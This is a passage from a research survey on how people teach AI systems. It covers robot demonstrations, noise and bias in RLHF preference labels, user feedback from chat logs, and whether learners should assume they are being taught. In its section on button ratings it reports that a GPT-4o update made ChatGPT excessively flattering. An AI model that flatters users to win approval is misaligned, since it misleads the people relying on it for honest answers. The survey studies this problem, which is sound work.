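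Everyone first taught two skills, moving to a point and moving to a line, without help. They then taught moving to a point for eight more rounds. Half of them saw the ideal arrow next to their own after each of these demonstrations. Finally, everyone taught both skills again without help. The researchers measured the error as the distance between the numbers in the robot's learned controller and those in the correct one. The table shows how much this error fell among the people who had seen the ideal arrows.

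| Test | Simulated arm | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Trained skill, with ideal arrows still appearing | 69.40% | 88.26% |
| Trained skill, without them | 51% | about 76% |
| New skill, without them | 50.03% | 77.34% |

The paper reports improvements of 78.83% on the trained skill and 63.69% on the new one. These are the averages of the first and last rows, so the higher figure comes from people who were still seeing the right answers. The groups that never saw the ideal arrows improved much less or not at all.

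Novices learned which action to give in a situation that somebody else had chosen. The results don't show that they learned to choose better situations or to handle an arm more skilfully. With the real arm, the correct movement was always one-fifth of the remaining distance to the target. Unguided people tended to draw long arrows towards the target, and later corrected the direction but not the length. The correct movement for the new skill was also one-fifth of the remaining distance, but to a line, so people may have reused what they had learned about arrow length.

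The novices' long arrows might have worked for a learner that inferred goals, because an arrow pointing straight at the target clearly shows where the arm should go. This robot used ridge regression to copy both the direction and size of each movement, so it learned from the long arrows to move too far.

*Training People to Reward Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2025) applied the same approach to evaluative feedback. Twenty novices used a slider to score eight movements the researchers had chosen. The correct scores were counterintuitive because they penalised large movements and did not depend on direction. In one training example, a movement that reached the target got the lowest possible score.

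After guided practice, the error in the robot's path fell by 89% on the trained skill. The novices carried over what they had learned about scoring to a new skill, where their scores were 64% closer to the correct ones. The robot's error on the new skill fell by 70%, but this wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.27), so it isn't clear that the robot benefited.

### Discarding unreliable demonstrations

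Developers often receive demonstrations too late to train the people who gave them, but developers can still remove some of the data. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to do this that uses the robot's failures.

One of their examples is picking up a spoon by the edge of its bowl. A person can make this work during a demonstration, but the spoon may slip when the robot copies the grasp. Suppose 60% of the demonstrations use a strategy that works for the robot 90% of the time, and the rest use one that works 40% of the time. A policy that copies this mixture will succeed 70% of the time, while a policy trained only on the stronger strategy could succeed 90% of the time.

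The method first trains a policy on all the demonstrations and lets the robot try the task. A classifier then learns to tell the robot's successful attempts from its failures. The method discards demonstrations that look too much like the failures and trains a new policy on the rest. To keep the classifier from learning the quirks of one version of the policy, the researchers test it on attempts by another version. Nobody has to judge the demonstrations, but a person or an automated check has to record whether each attempt succeeded.

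In a simulated task with a square peg, using a classifier to filter out some demonstrations raised the average success rate from 80% to 94%. On four tasks with real robot arms, the gains averaged almost 30 percentage points. The classifier rejected demonstrations in which the robot grasped a marker pen by the edge of its cap, for instance, or approached a strawberry from above.

In most of these tests, the researchers scripted the demonstrations or deliberately varied how they performed the task. The results show that the method can find unreliable strategies, but not how common such strategies are among novices. For a harder task, filling a cup with jellybeans, the researchers used 124 crowdsourced demonstrations and 100 from experts. Filtering raised the success rate on the whole task from 0% to 20%.

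The method mainly selects strategies that suit a particular robot and policy, rather than filtering out clumsy control, since all of the demonstrations had succeeded. It can also make gaps in coverage worse, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. If the policy fails in an unusual situation because it has seen too few examples, the classifier may treat those examples as unreliable. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend filtering only for the final stage of training on a task, because variety is more useful in earlier stages.

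### What the recordings leave out

These studies show that novices repeat themselves and leave gaps when they teach robots, as they do when they choose labelled examples. None of the studies compares people teaching a robot with people just using it to do a task, so they don't show whether novices also make informative detours.

Existing recordings may not settle this. None of these studies identifies a large robot dataset that records what its demonstrators were trying to teach. Vanc and colleagues recorded the robot's position, its gripper and the view from its camera. If an arm pauses or turns twice in such a recording, the person may have been emphasising a step or looking for the right button on the joystick. Hou and Eiben did ask people to describe how they had chosen what to show, but they had only 26 participants.

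## Preference data used to train language models

Preference data for a language model often contain only a question, two answers and a mark showing which answer a person preferred, whereas a recording of a robot demonstration shows a whole movement. Developers use preference data in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three stages. The developer first trains the language model to imitate sample answers. People called annotators then compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Finally, the developer trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

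### Who chooses what

In the usual procedure, the developer supplies the answers and often the questions too. The people teaching the angry face could build any of 65,536 faces, but an annotator who wants a model to write shorter answers can't write one or ask for a pair that differs only in length. They can choose the shorter answer when one comes up, but the reward model may learn to favor something else about that answer.

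Some projects leave more to the person. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which participants wrote their own opening prompts, rated answers from up to four models from 1 to 100, and then gave reasons for their favourite. ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers to choose between, and *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presumes that their choices will train a future reward model.

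Someone other than the annotator may decide what the model should learn. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes one role in which annotators extend the designers' views to cases that the designers have no time to judge. These annotators should answer as the designers would, and the designers can overrule them. In another role, the annotators' judgements are evidence, for instance of what a community considers harmful. An annotator in this role who exaggerates to make a point makes the evidence less accurate.

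### From votes to rewards

Most reward models rely on the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends on the gap between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

This is the Boltzmann model with two options and β = 1. A reward gap of 0 gives A a 50% chance, and a gap of 0.4 gives it 60%. Training uses the formula in reverse to estimate rewards from votes. If a share p of the votes goes to A, the best-fitting gap is ln(p / (1 − p)).

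Suppose annotators would choose A over B 60% of the time if they reported their own judgments, which would give a fitted reward gap of about 0.4. If they instead choose A 90% of the time to signal that it is better, the fitted gap is ln 9, or about 2.2. The reward model cannot distinguish this from a case where A really is that much better.

If annotators exaggerated every difference in the same proportion, the answers would keep their order and the developer could correct the scale with a single number. Uneven exaggeration is more harmful because it can change the order. Suppose a friendly tone is worth 0.4 to people and an extra correct fact is worth 1. A reward model trained on ordinary votes scores a curt answer with the fact higher than a friendly one without it. If annotators deliberately favor friendliness when they vote, so that it appears to be worth 2.2, the reward model scores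 the friendly answer higher.

Random mistakes and shared biases change the fitted gap in other ways. This table uses invented numbers for the same pair of answers.

| What the annotators do | Votes for A | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as they see it | 60% | 0.4 |
| Answer as they see it, but record one label in five the wrong way round | 56% | 0.24 |
| Add 0.6 to the value of B because it is longer | 45% | −0.2 |
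| Vote for A to make the point that it is better | 90% | 2.2 |

Collecting more votes would make these estimates more precise but wouldn't correct them. Random mistakes shrink the gap but leave the better answer ahead, whereas a bias shared by many annotators can put the wrong answer first. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that stressful working conditions could bias many annotators in the same direction, and averaging their votes wouldn't remove that bias. They propose ways to test for this but haven't measured an effect.

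### How noisy the labels are

Individual annotators don't agree very well. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) measured agreement between single raters of text at 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement. The study estimates that moderately reliable data would cost three times as much to collect, and data with good reliability nine times as much. But people can disagree because they want different things, so a better test of noise is whether the same person gives the same answer twice.

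In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether annotations reflect real preferences. They looked in the PRISM dataset for nearly identical exchanges that the same person had rated more than once. In 136 of 683 pairs, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. One participant saw a model reply to "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help, and rated this exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, and it is hard to see what a model could learn from those ratings.

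The researchers also examined PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were. One annotator gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of equivalent prompts, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that these inconsistencies are more than noise because they shift ratings in one direction. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as about 13 points less harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

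The scale could explain part of this pattern, because someone who rates every dangerous prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. PluriHarms annotators also rated prompts one at a time instead of choosing between answers, so the 18.6% isn't an error rate for preference data. A changed verdict isn't necessarily a better one, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this kind of filtering would improve a reward model.

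Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how much label noise reward models tolerate by randomly flipping labels in a preference dataset from Anthropic. Halving the average reward gap required flipping about 16% of the labels for a small model and 33% for a larger one. The small model's figure is close to what the Bradley-Terry formula gives for a clear-cut pair. If 90% of votes favor one response, flipping a random 16% of all votes cuts the fitted gap from 2.2 to about 1.2.

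The usual quality check is how often the reward model picks the preferred answer. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered that rate by only 0.9 percentage points, so the check barely showed the damage. Which pairs were flipped mattered more than how many. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the closest answers nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the 30% with the clearest difference left most of it intact. People are also most likely to waver on close pairs.

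### What people reward without saying so

Annotators may also share tastes that have little to do with what the developer asked them to judge. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists several, including tastes for long answers, particular formatting and flattery. It notes that developers can detect and correct a bias towards length fairly easily, but that flattery is harder to deal with and often falls outside the criteria they give annotators.

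Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, studied a preference for familiar text, which they call *typicality bias*. They used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for how correct and how helpful each answer is. From it they took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same rating for correctness. To measure how typical an answer was, they used the probability that a base model, one trained on general text but not yet on human preferences, would write it. Their model of the ratings is

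reward = true quality + w · log(probability under the base model).

People rated more typical answers as more helpful. If they didn't care about typicality, w would be zero, but it was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

Training can turn this mild preference into a strong tendency in the model. Zhang and colleagues show that, among equally good answers, the trained model's probabilities are proportional to the base model's raised to the power 1 + w/b, where b is the strength of the penalty for departing from the base model. Suppose the base model tells one joke 80% of the time and an equally good one 20% of the time. If w equals b, the exponent is 2, and the trained model tells the first joke 94% of the time. This could help explain why trained models repeat themselves so often.

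Two equally correct answers can still differ in how clear or complete they are, and the more typical one may be more helpful, so some of the measured bias could be good judgement. Annotators who reward typical text also aren't necessarily teaching, unlike the people who used a toothbrush to teach "graspable". The annotators didn't choose the answers, and someone who simply liked familiar text would give the same ratings with no thought of teaching.

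Chen and colleagues compared what people say they want with what they reward, in an analysis of 1,396 people and 29,347 answers. Before the conversations, the PRISM participants rated how much they cared about seven qualities, and on average they rated helpfulness and factual accuracy highest. The table shows how a person's rating changed when an answer had more of a feature than the other answers to the same prompt, with the other measured features held constant.

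| Feature of the answer | Change in rating per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.6 points |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.7 |
| Lists and headings | +1.9 |
| Coherence | +1.6 |
| Words of caution | +0.1 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | −2.1 |

Length had the strongest association with participants' ratings, although nobody had asked them about it. On average, the seven stated priorities didn't reliably predict how much weight people gave to the textual features meant to represent those priorities.

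People may still have described their own priorities accurately. The number of cautionary words in an answer, for example, was a poor measure of how safe readers thought it was. When Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' impressions of each model, people's stated priorities did match their ratings. Those who cared relatively more about creativity tended to give higher ratings to models that others found creative. Participants also perceived longer answers as more informative, so some who appeared to reward length may have been rewarding information.

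The participants' written comments were more useful than the questionnaire. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, and people who had asked for more detail gave it more weight. Developers can also learn directly from a comment such as "this should be shorter" what they would otherwise need many votes to work out.

But written reasons aren't always a reliable guide to the vote they accompany. In another experiment, Wu asked 50 people to choose between AI answers and then explain their choices. In a fifth of the trials, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected. People failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps. One person chose an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as specific and accurate, although it said that Lucifer is a planet. The explanation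 page showed only one answer, which made swaps harder to spot. Some people who didn't report a swap also still gave reasons that fitted their original choice.

Horter, Markham and colleagues tried to correct for errors of reasoning in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026). One of their examples is the Linda problem, in which people read about a politically active woman and judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In their method, a language model estimates the probability D that a label reflects such a bias, and the training then uses a different β for each label:

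β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))).

The threshold θ sets the probability of bias at which the method begins to reduce a label's influence, and k sets how sharply that influence falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a label with a 20% chance of being biased gets a β of 0.95 and keeps most of its influence, while one with an 80% chance gets 0.05 and loses nearly all of it. Because β depends on the chosen answer rather than the question, a correct answer to the Linda problem still counts in full.

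Language models trained this way chose the biased answer less often, even when most training labels favoured it. However, the researchers made these labels themselves, usually by marking the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. The experiment shows that the correction can work, but not how often real annotators make these mistakes.

### Do annotators label in order to teach?

Annotators who care how a model turns out may misreport their preferences to pull it towards what they want. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that existing training methods give them an incentive to do so, and that a single annotator who misreports can make the resulting model almost arbitrarily worse. Methods that remove the incentive also reduce performance, unless the developer can make further assumptions.

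This depends on the annotators being able to change how often they vote for A. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that if each annotator always gives the same answer to the same comparison, and so can lie only about which answer they prefer, RLHF approaches a voting rule under which annotators gain nothing by lying. The annotators in the worked example could raise 60% to 90% because they were wavering between A and B. If 60% of them had firmly preferred A and 40% B, none could have exaggerated their preference, because they could have changed their votes only by voting against it.

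These results concern incentives and don't show that annotators act on them. The closest experimental evidence is from Treiman and colleagues, who found that people playing the ultimatum game rejected more unfair offers when they were training an AI. Teaching should be easier for annotators, because choosing an answer doesn't cost them money the way rejecting an offer does. But they may also care less about what the AI learns, especially if they are working through hundreds of strangers' questions.

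No published experiment appears to test directly whether annotators choose labels in order to teach. Researchers could run one by giving the same pairs of answers to two groups and telling only one group that its choices would train a model. If the informed group favoured the same answers by larger majorities, it would probably be emphasising its existing preferences. If it favoured different answers, such as less flattering ones, it would probably be teaching the model how to behave. Existing datasets can't provide this comparison because paid annotators usually know what their labels are for.

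Wu's swaps are weak evidence against deliberate teaching, because someone who picked an answer to make a particular point should quickly notice when the page shows the opposite one. But the participants were doing a short online task, and professional annotators may care more about the result.

### Changing how people compare

A developer can ask annotators to choose in the way the algorithm assumes, instead of working out how they already choose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tried this with short paths taken by a delivery vehicle through a grid. It compared two assumptions about how people choose between paths. One is that people prefer the path with the higher *partial return*, the total reward collected along it. The other is that they prefer the path with the lower *regret*, which measures how far the vehicle's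 decisions fall short of the best ones available.

Suppose a vehicle is four moves from its destination. It loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for arriving. One three-move path collects three coins and ends five moves from the destination. Another three-move path heads straight for the destination and ends one move away. The first path has earned 0 points and the second has lost 3, so under the logistic formula, partial return predicts that the first will be preferred with a probability of 95%. If the vehicle then drives straight to its destination, it finishes with 45 points after the first path and 46 after the second. Regret therefore predicts that the second path will be preferred, with a probability of 73%.

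People can reasonably judge by either partial return or regret. In the researchers' example, someone judging by partial return would rate winning a lottery above losing it, while someone judging by regret would call buying the ticket a mistake. An algorithm that assumes people use one of these will misinterpret the preferences of those who use the other.

The researchers taught everyone the true rewards, so they could check each vote against both assumptions. They then tried to shift people's votes towards one assumption or the other.

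| What the researchers did | People per group | Votes closer to partial return? | Votes closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the partial return or regret of each path | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it, then changed the game | 10 | Yes | No clear change |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Slightly, but not significantly |

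Displaying the numbers is only a proof of concept, because a developer who knew them would already know the rewards. Rewording the question is the easiest option. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", the alternative versions asked which path had better immediate outcomes or which reflected better decision-making. Both versions led to better reward functions when the algorithm assumed that people judged the paths by the criterion in the question.

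Votes that followed the taught calculation more closely didn't always help the learner. People who had learned to calculate partial return followed it closely, but the algorithm learned worse reward functions from their votes than from those of untrained people. The researchers attribute this to partial return itself, which leaves too many reward functions consistent with the votes. In the changed game, people who had learned to calculate regret followed it no more closely than untrained people did, perhaps because they were tired. Untrained people also already followed regret quite well, which left less room for improvement.

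These groups were small, and the researchers excluded many people for misunderstanding the task or not paying attention. In the rewording experiment they excluded 33 of 60 people. In the first teaching experiment they excluded nearly half of the untrained group but only 1 of the 11 people who learned about regret, so the groups may have differed in more than their training.

Like the instructions for teaching the angry face, this approach adapts the teacher to the learner. It is less useful for ordinary language model training, where annotators usually judge a single answer and the two assumptions mostly coincide. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect it to be more useful when people judge long conversations or tasks with many steps.

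### Feedback from ordinary conversations

Users also comment on answers without being asked, which gives developers free feedback. Researchers often study these comments in WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who received free access to GPT models in return for sharing their logs. *WildReward* (2026) examined 10,000 follow-up messages and found that about 82% expressed no opinion of the previous answer and 17% were negative, which leaves about 1% for praise. The people who trained virtual dogs kept praising correct steps for days, whereas chat users mostly comment when something goes wrong. When a user moves on without comment, the answer may often have been good enough.

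*WildFeedback* (2024) counted whole conversations instead, and found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in about 19,000 of the 148,715 that had more than one turn, or about 12.8%. The two studies defined feedback differently, and deciding what counts isn't easy. GPT-4 classified the conversations for *WildFeedback*. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, its agreement with human experts was 0.69 for satisfaction but only 0.50 for dissatisfaction.

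A user who writes "revise it" probably wants a better answer now and isn't thinking about future models, which would make them a literal human in the terms used for demonstrations. The complaint can still be informative, but it may be unfair. *WildReward* describes users who objected when a model correctly refused a sensitive request. A learner that treated these complaints as valid would learn to comply with such requests.

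Training on button ratings can also go wrong. In 2025, OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-4o had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. One cause, as Frik, Bernd and colleagues recount in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), was an additional reward signal based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users may have liked each flattering answer without wanting a model that flattered them routinely. A thumbs-up also doesn't show what the user liked about an answer, and even the answer's speed might affect the rating. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where people enter their own prompts and vote on the answers, and warns that faster answers may seem more fluent or reliable regardless of their content.

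### Choosing the prompt

Unlike most annotators, chat users write the prompt, so they can state a rule, paste in examples or describe a near-miss. The model can use this for the rest of the conversation, even though its weights don't change. This makes chat users more like the people who drew their own examples of the letter alpha than like people choosing between two ready-made answers.

What users write depends on their goals. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) compares WildChat with conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people rank answers from two anonymous models. Arena users come to test the models, and their conversations are shorter, with more edge cases and poorly defined tasks. WildChat users, who have work to do, give longer and more complex instructions. Arena users may therefore be better at finding a model's limits, while WildChat users have more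 reason to explain what they want.

Neither collection records what users had in mind before they started typing. Researchers can see each instruction and its answer, but they can't tell how many wrong interpretations the instruction left open or whether a well-chosen example would have ruled them out. Measuring that would take an experiment in which researchers set the target, as they did with the angry face.

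The most effective wording may also be one that people wouldn't think of. Zhang and colleagues found that asking a model for several answers together with their probabilities made its creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly for one answer at a time. Someone used to asking friends for a joke would have little reason to ask for five jokes and the probability of each.

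## Should the learner assume that it is being taught?

Developers have to decide how a learner should interpret votes, chat logs and robot recordings, even though these rarely show what the person was trying to do. If people are trying to teach, a pedagogic learner, which assumes it is being taught, can learn more from the same input because it also considers what they chose not to show. If they aren't, it will see meaning in choices that weren't meant to convey any.

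### A game with one shared reward

The case for the learner assuming it is being taught starts from the idea that the person and the machine want the same thing. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot are both rewarded according to the human's reward function, which only the human knows at the start. The human therefore has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, although neither is rewarded for teaching or learning itself.

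In one example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that only the human knows. The human goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. A human who considers only their own turn makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects this behaviour infers that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on their own turn but gains 4.1 on the robot's. Making one of each is the human's best choice whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. An expert's ordinary behaviour is therefore not always the best demonstration, even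 for a robot that expects that behaviour.

But the robot doesn't need to expect teaching for this to work. A robot that expected teaching would infer that θ is between 0.45 and 0.55, while one that didn't would infer that it is exactly 0.5, but both would make 50 of each. The robot in the paper's simulations didn't expect teaching either, and learned 500 random reward functions by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. On a map with two valuable areas, an expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, while a demonstration designed to teach visited both. The robot learned more from the teaching demonstrations, even though it didn't assume it was being taught. These results give people a reason to teach, but they provide less evidence about whether the learner should assume that people do.

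### Waiting as a signal

The learner's interpretation matters more when the human's action could mean several things. In an example from *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017), a human wants soup, but the robot initially believes the human wants salad. On the second turn, the human waits instead of adding spinach. A pedagogic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it helps make soup. A literal robot sees the same actions but doesn't work out the recipe.

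In simulations with four possible recipes, the human and robot cooked the right meal 97% of the time when the human taught and the robot expected it, and 46% of the time when neither was true. These simulated humans made occasional mistakes (β = 5). With much less reliable humans (β = 1), the figures were 29% and 24%.

This comparison changes the human and the robot together, so we can't tell which change made the difference. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) separated the two in a similar cooking task by pairing every type of simulated human with every type of robot. The table shows how often each pair made the right recipe.

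| Human's behaviour | Robot expects teaching without mistakes | Robot expects teaching with mistakes | Robot expects no teaching and no mistakes | Robot expects no teaching, with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches, no mistakes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Teaches, some mistakes | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Doesn't teach, no mistakes | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Doesn't teach, some mistakes | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

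Most of the improvement came from the human. When the human taught, a literal robot that expected no mistakes did as well as the pedagogic robots. Only the literal robot that expected mistakes did worse, perhaps because it could dismiss a signal as a mistake.

Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which 12 people, most with technical backgrounds, cooked with a virtual robot of each kind. The researchers told them which robot was a "student" that expected teaching and which was an "observer" that would just watch. The pedagogic robot did significantly better when there were five possible recipes, but not when there were fewer. Ten people preferred it. Many said they had behaved much the same way with both robots, and one had picked ingredients "to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible". The results are encouraging, but the study was tiny, and designers can't always count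 on users having read a description of the robot.

A signal also works only if both sides understand it the same way. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a person has a blue button and a red button and wants the robot to fetch a blue or a red object. Pressing blue for the blue object seems natural, but pressing blue for the red object works just as well if both expect it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate the best strategies for a human and a robot that can agree on everything in advance, and acknowledge that this is infeasible with real people.

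### Using the habits people already have

Researchers can study how people teach and build a learner around that, instead of calculating what an ideal teacher would do. Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, tried this with regular expressions, patterns that programmers use to search text. They described four patterns in plain English, such as "exactly five digits", and asked people to write examples that would help a friend learn them. Each example could either fit the pattern or not fit it. The analysis covers 39 people.

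They wrote between 1 and 13 examples per pattern and mislabelled 6.6% of them. They often wrote a string that fit the pattern and then changed it slightly so that it didn't, such as 12345 followed by 1234. Many people failed to use near-misses like these when teaching the angry face. The examples also came in groups of similar strings, and 102 of the 130 groups began with a string that fit.

The researchers then compared a literal and a pedagogic Bayesian learner on these examples. The pedagogic learner used the Bayesian teaching equation, extended with a preference for few and short examples. Suppose the learner sees that 12345 fits the rule and 1234A doesn't. Both "exactly five digits" and "any number of digits" are possible, but a pedagogic learner can consider that someone teaching the second rule would probably have shown numbers of different lengths.

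Across a range of settings, the pedagogic learner generally gave the right rule a higher probability and never did noticeably worse. In one of the most favourable cases, the probabilities were 0.8 and 0.25. However, the learners chose among only three rules, the right one and two that the researchers had picked. People who saw the same examples came up with others, such as that the digits had to be in increasing order. Everyone who wrote examples was trying to teach, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a learner expects teaching and doesn't get it. Ouyang and Frank add that mislabelled examples could be especially harmful to a learner that expects a helpful teacher.

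### What a wrong assumption costs

The example of the park shows how a pedagogic learner can go wrong. A literal human takes the pavement half of the time even if the grass is allowed. On seeing this, a literal learner that starts from even odds therefore calculates

P(allowed | pavement) = (1/2 · 1/2) / (1/2 · 1/2 + 1/2 · 1) = 1/3.

A pedagogic learner puts this probability at 0, because a pedagogic human would have taken the grass.

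Suppose the robot now has to cross the park itself. It gains 3 points for crossing the grass if that is allowed, loses 1 point if it isn't, and gets nothing for taking the pavement. The literal learner's expected gain from the grass is 3 · 1/3 − 1 · 2/3 = 1/3 of a point, so it crosses the grass. The pedagogic learner stays on the pavement. Both cross the grass if they saw the person do so. The table shows their average earnings.

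| | Pedagogic learner | Literal learner |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | 1.5 | 1 |
| Literal human | 0.75 | 1 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairs come in the same order in any game where the human and the learner share a payoff. Write U(human, learner) for the payoff, with P for pedagogic and L for literal. Then

U(P, P) ≥ U(P, L) ≥ U(L, L) ≥ U(L, P).

The proof takes one step for each inequality:

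- U(P, P) ≥ U(P, L), because the pedagogic learner is defined as the best possible response to the pedagogic human.
- U(P, L) ≥ U(L, L), because the pedagogic human adapts to the literal learner, and so does at least as well with it as the literal human does.
- U(L, L) ≥ U(L, P), because the literal learner is the best possible response to the literal human.

It follows that a literal learner with a pedagogic human does at least as well as a pedagogic learner with a literal human. Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal assumption is safer. It does have the better worst case, since the literal learner never does worse than U(L, L), while the pedagogic learner can fall to U(L, P).

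But a developer chooses the learner, not its users, so the relevant comparison is between two learners with the same people. For that comparison, the ranking shows only that each learner does better than the other when people behave as it expects. In the park, if a share p of people are pedagogic, the pedagogic learner earns 0.75 + 0.75p on average and the literal learner earns 1, so the pedagogic learner is better if more than a third of people are pedagogic. The threshold could be much higher or lower in another game, and the proof doesn't show how many people teach.

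The second step of the proof also assumes that people's efforts to teach do no harm. Katt and Kaski examine what happens when they do, in a paper in the collection *ToM4AI 2026* (edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). They simulated users who scored options for an AI that was looking for the option they liked best. The users chose scores to steer the AI towards the right answer, rather than scoring honestly. The AI did much better than it did with honest scores when the users understood what it believed, but it did poorly when they were wrong about its initial beliefs.

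In a second simulation, users chose which items to label for a recommendation system. Users who labelled their favourites and the items they barely disliked taught it much less efficiently than users who labelled items at random. Katt and Kaski consider labelling favourites and barely disliked items a reasonable strategy for a person. Real people have made similar mistakes, such as the novices whose long arrows taught a robot arm to move too far. A literal learner can therefore still learn poorly from people who try to teach it but misunderstand how it learns.

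### Both learners on the coloured tiles

Milli and Dragan tested the two kinds of learner on paths that people took across coloured tiles. On some paths, people were only trying to reach a goal, and on others they were also trying to show a partner which colours were safe. Each learner considered all eight possible combinations of safe and dangerous colours and guessed the most probable one. The models of doing and showing used the settings that had best reproduced these same people's paths, so the pedagogic learner had a better model of its teachers than would usually be available.

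The pedagogic learner did worst with people who were just crossing the grid. As the theory predicts, it was significantly less accurate with them than the literal learner was with people who were teaching. The theory also predicts that the pedagogic learner will be more accurate than the literal learner when people teach, but the literal learner was slightly more accurate. That difference wasn't statistically significant, so the result is best read as no benefit from assuming that people are teaching, even when they were.

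When simulated teachers followed the model exactly, the pedagogic learner did perform better. The problem must therefore be some difference between the model and real people. Some of the people asked to teach may have just been doing the task. The teaching model was the better description for 70.0% of the people asked to teach, while the literal model was the better description for 89.7% of those asked only to cross the grid.

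Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which only 70% of people taught. The pedagogic learner's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed. They also modeled people who switch between teaching and not teaching from step to step. When everyone taught on half of their steps, the single proportion that best fit the whole group, the pedagogic learner was 97% accurate. When each simulated person instead had the proportion that best fit a real participant, the pedagogic learner was again 90% accurate.

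Mixed motives therefore explain only some of the shortfall, because at 90% the pedagogic learner would still have beaten the literal one. Milli and Dragan attribute the rest to unidentified differences between people and the model. The literal learner performed better despite those differences, which they see as the strongest reason to prefer it. That conclusion is reasonable for this task, but it rests on a single dataset with about 30 people in each group.

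### When a better prediction makes a worse guess

Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pedagogic learner by giving it a more accurate model of people, the one in which people teach on some steps and not on others. The learner's guesses about the colours were no more accurate, even though this model predicted the teachers' paths far better than either of the pure models.

They use an invented dataset of nine observations to show how this can happen. In each observation, a person has one of two goals, A or B, and takes one of three actions, x, y or z. Two models give the probability of each action for each goal.

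| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times observed with goal A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Times observed with goal B | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Model 1, goal A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 1, goal B | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2, goal A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 2, goal B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 is better at predicting actions from goals. It gives the nine actions a combined probability of (2/3)⁶(1/3)³, or about 0.0033, four times Model 2's (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵.

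A learner needs to do the reverse and infer the goal from the action. Under both models, x can only mean A and z can only mean B, so the models differ only on y. If the learner starts from even odds, Model 1 gives each goal a probability of 1/2 after y. There are three such cases, so the probability of getting them all right is (1/2)³ = 0.125. Model 2 gives A a probability of 1/3 and B a probability of 2/3. As y came from A once and from B twice, its figure is (1/3)(2/3)² = 0.148. (The paper prints (1/3)(2/3)³, which is about 0.099 and would reverse the result, but the data contain only two cases of y with goal B, so the claim stands.)

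Model 1 leads in prediction because the probability it assigns to z matches how often z occurs. This doesn't help it infer the goal, because observing z is already enough to identify the goal.

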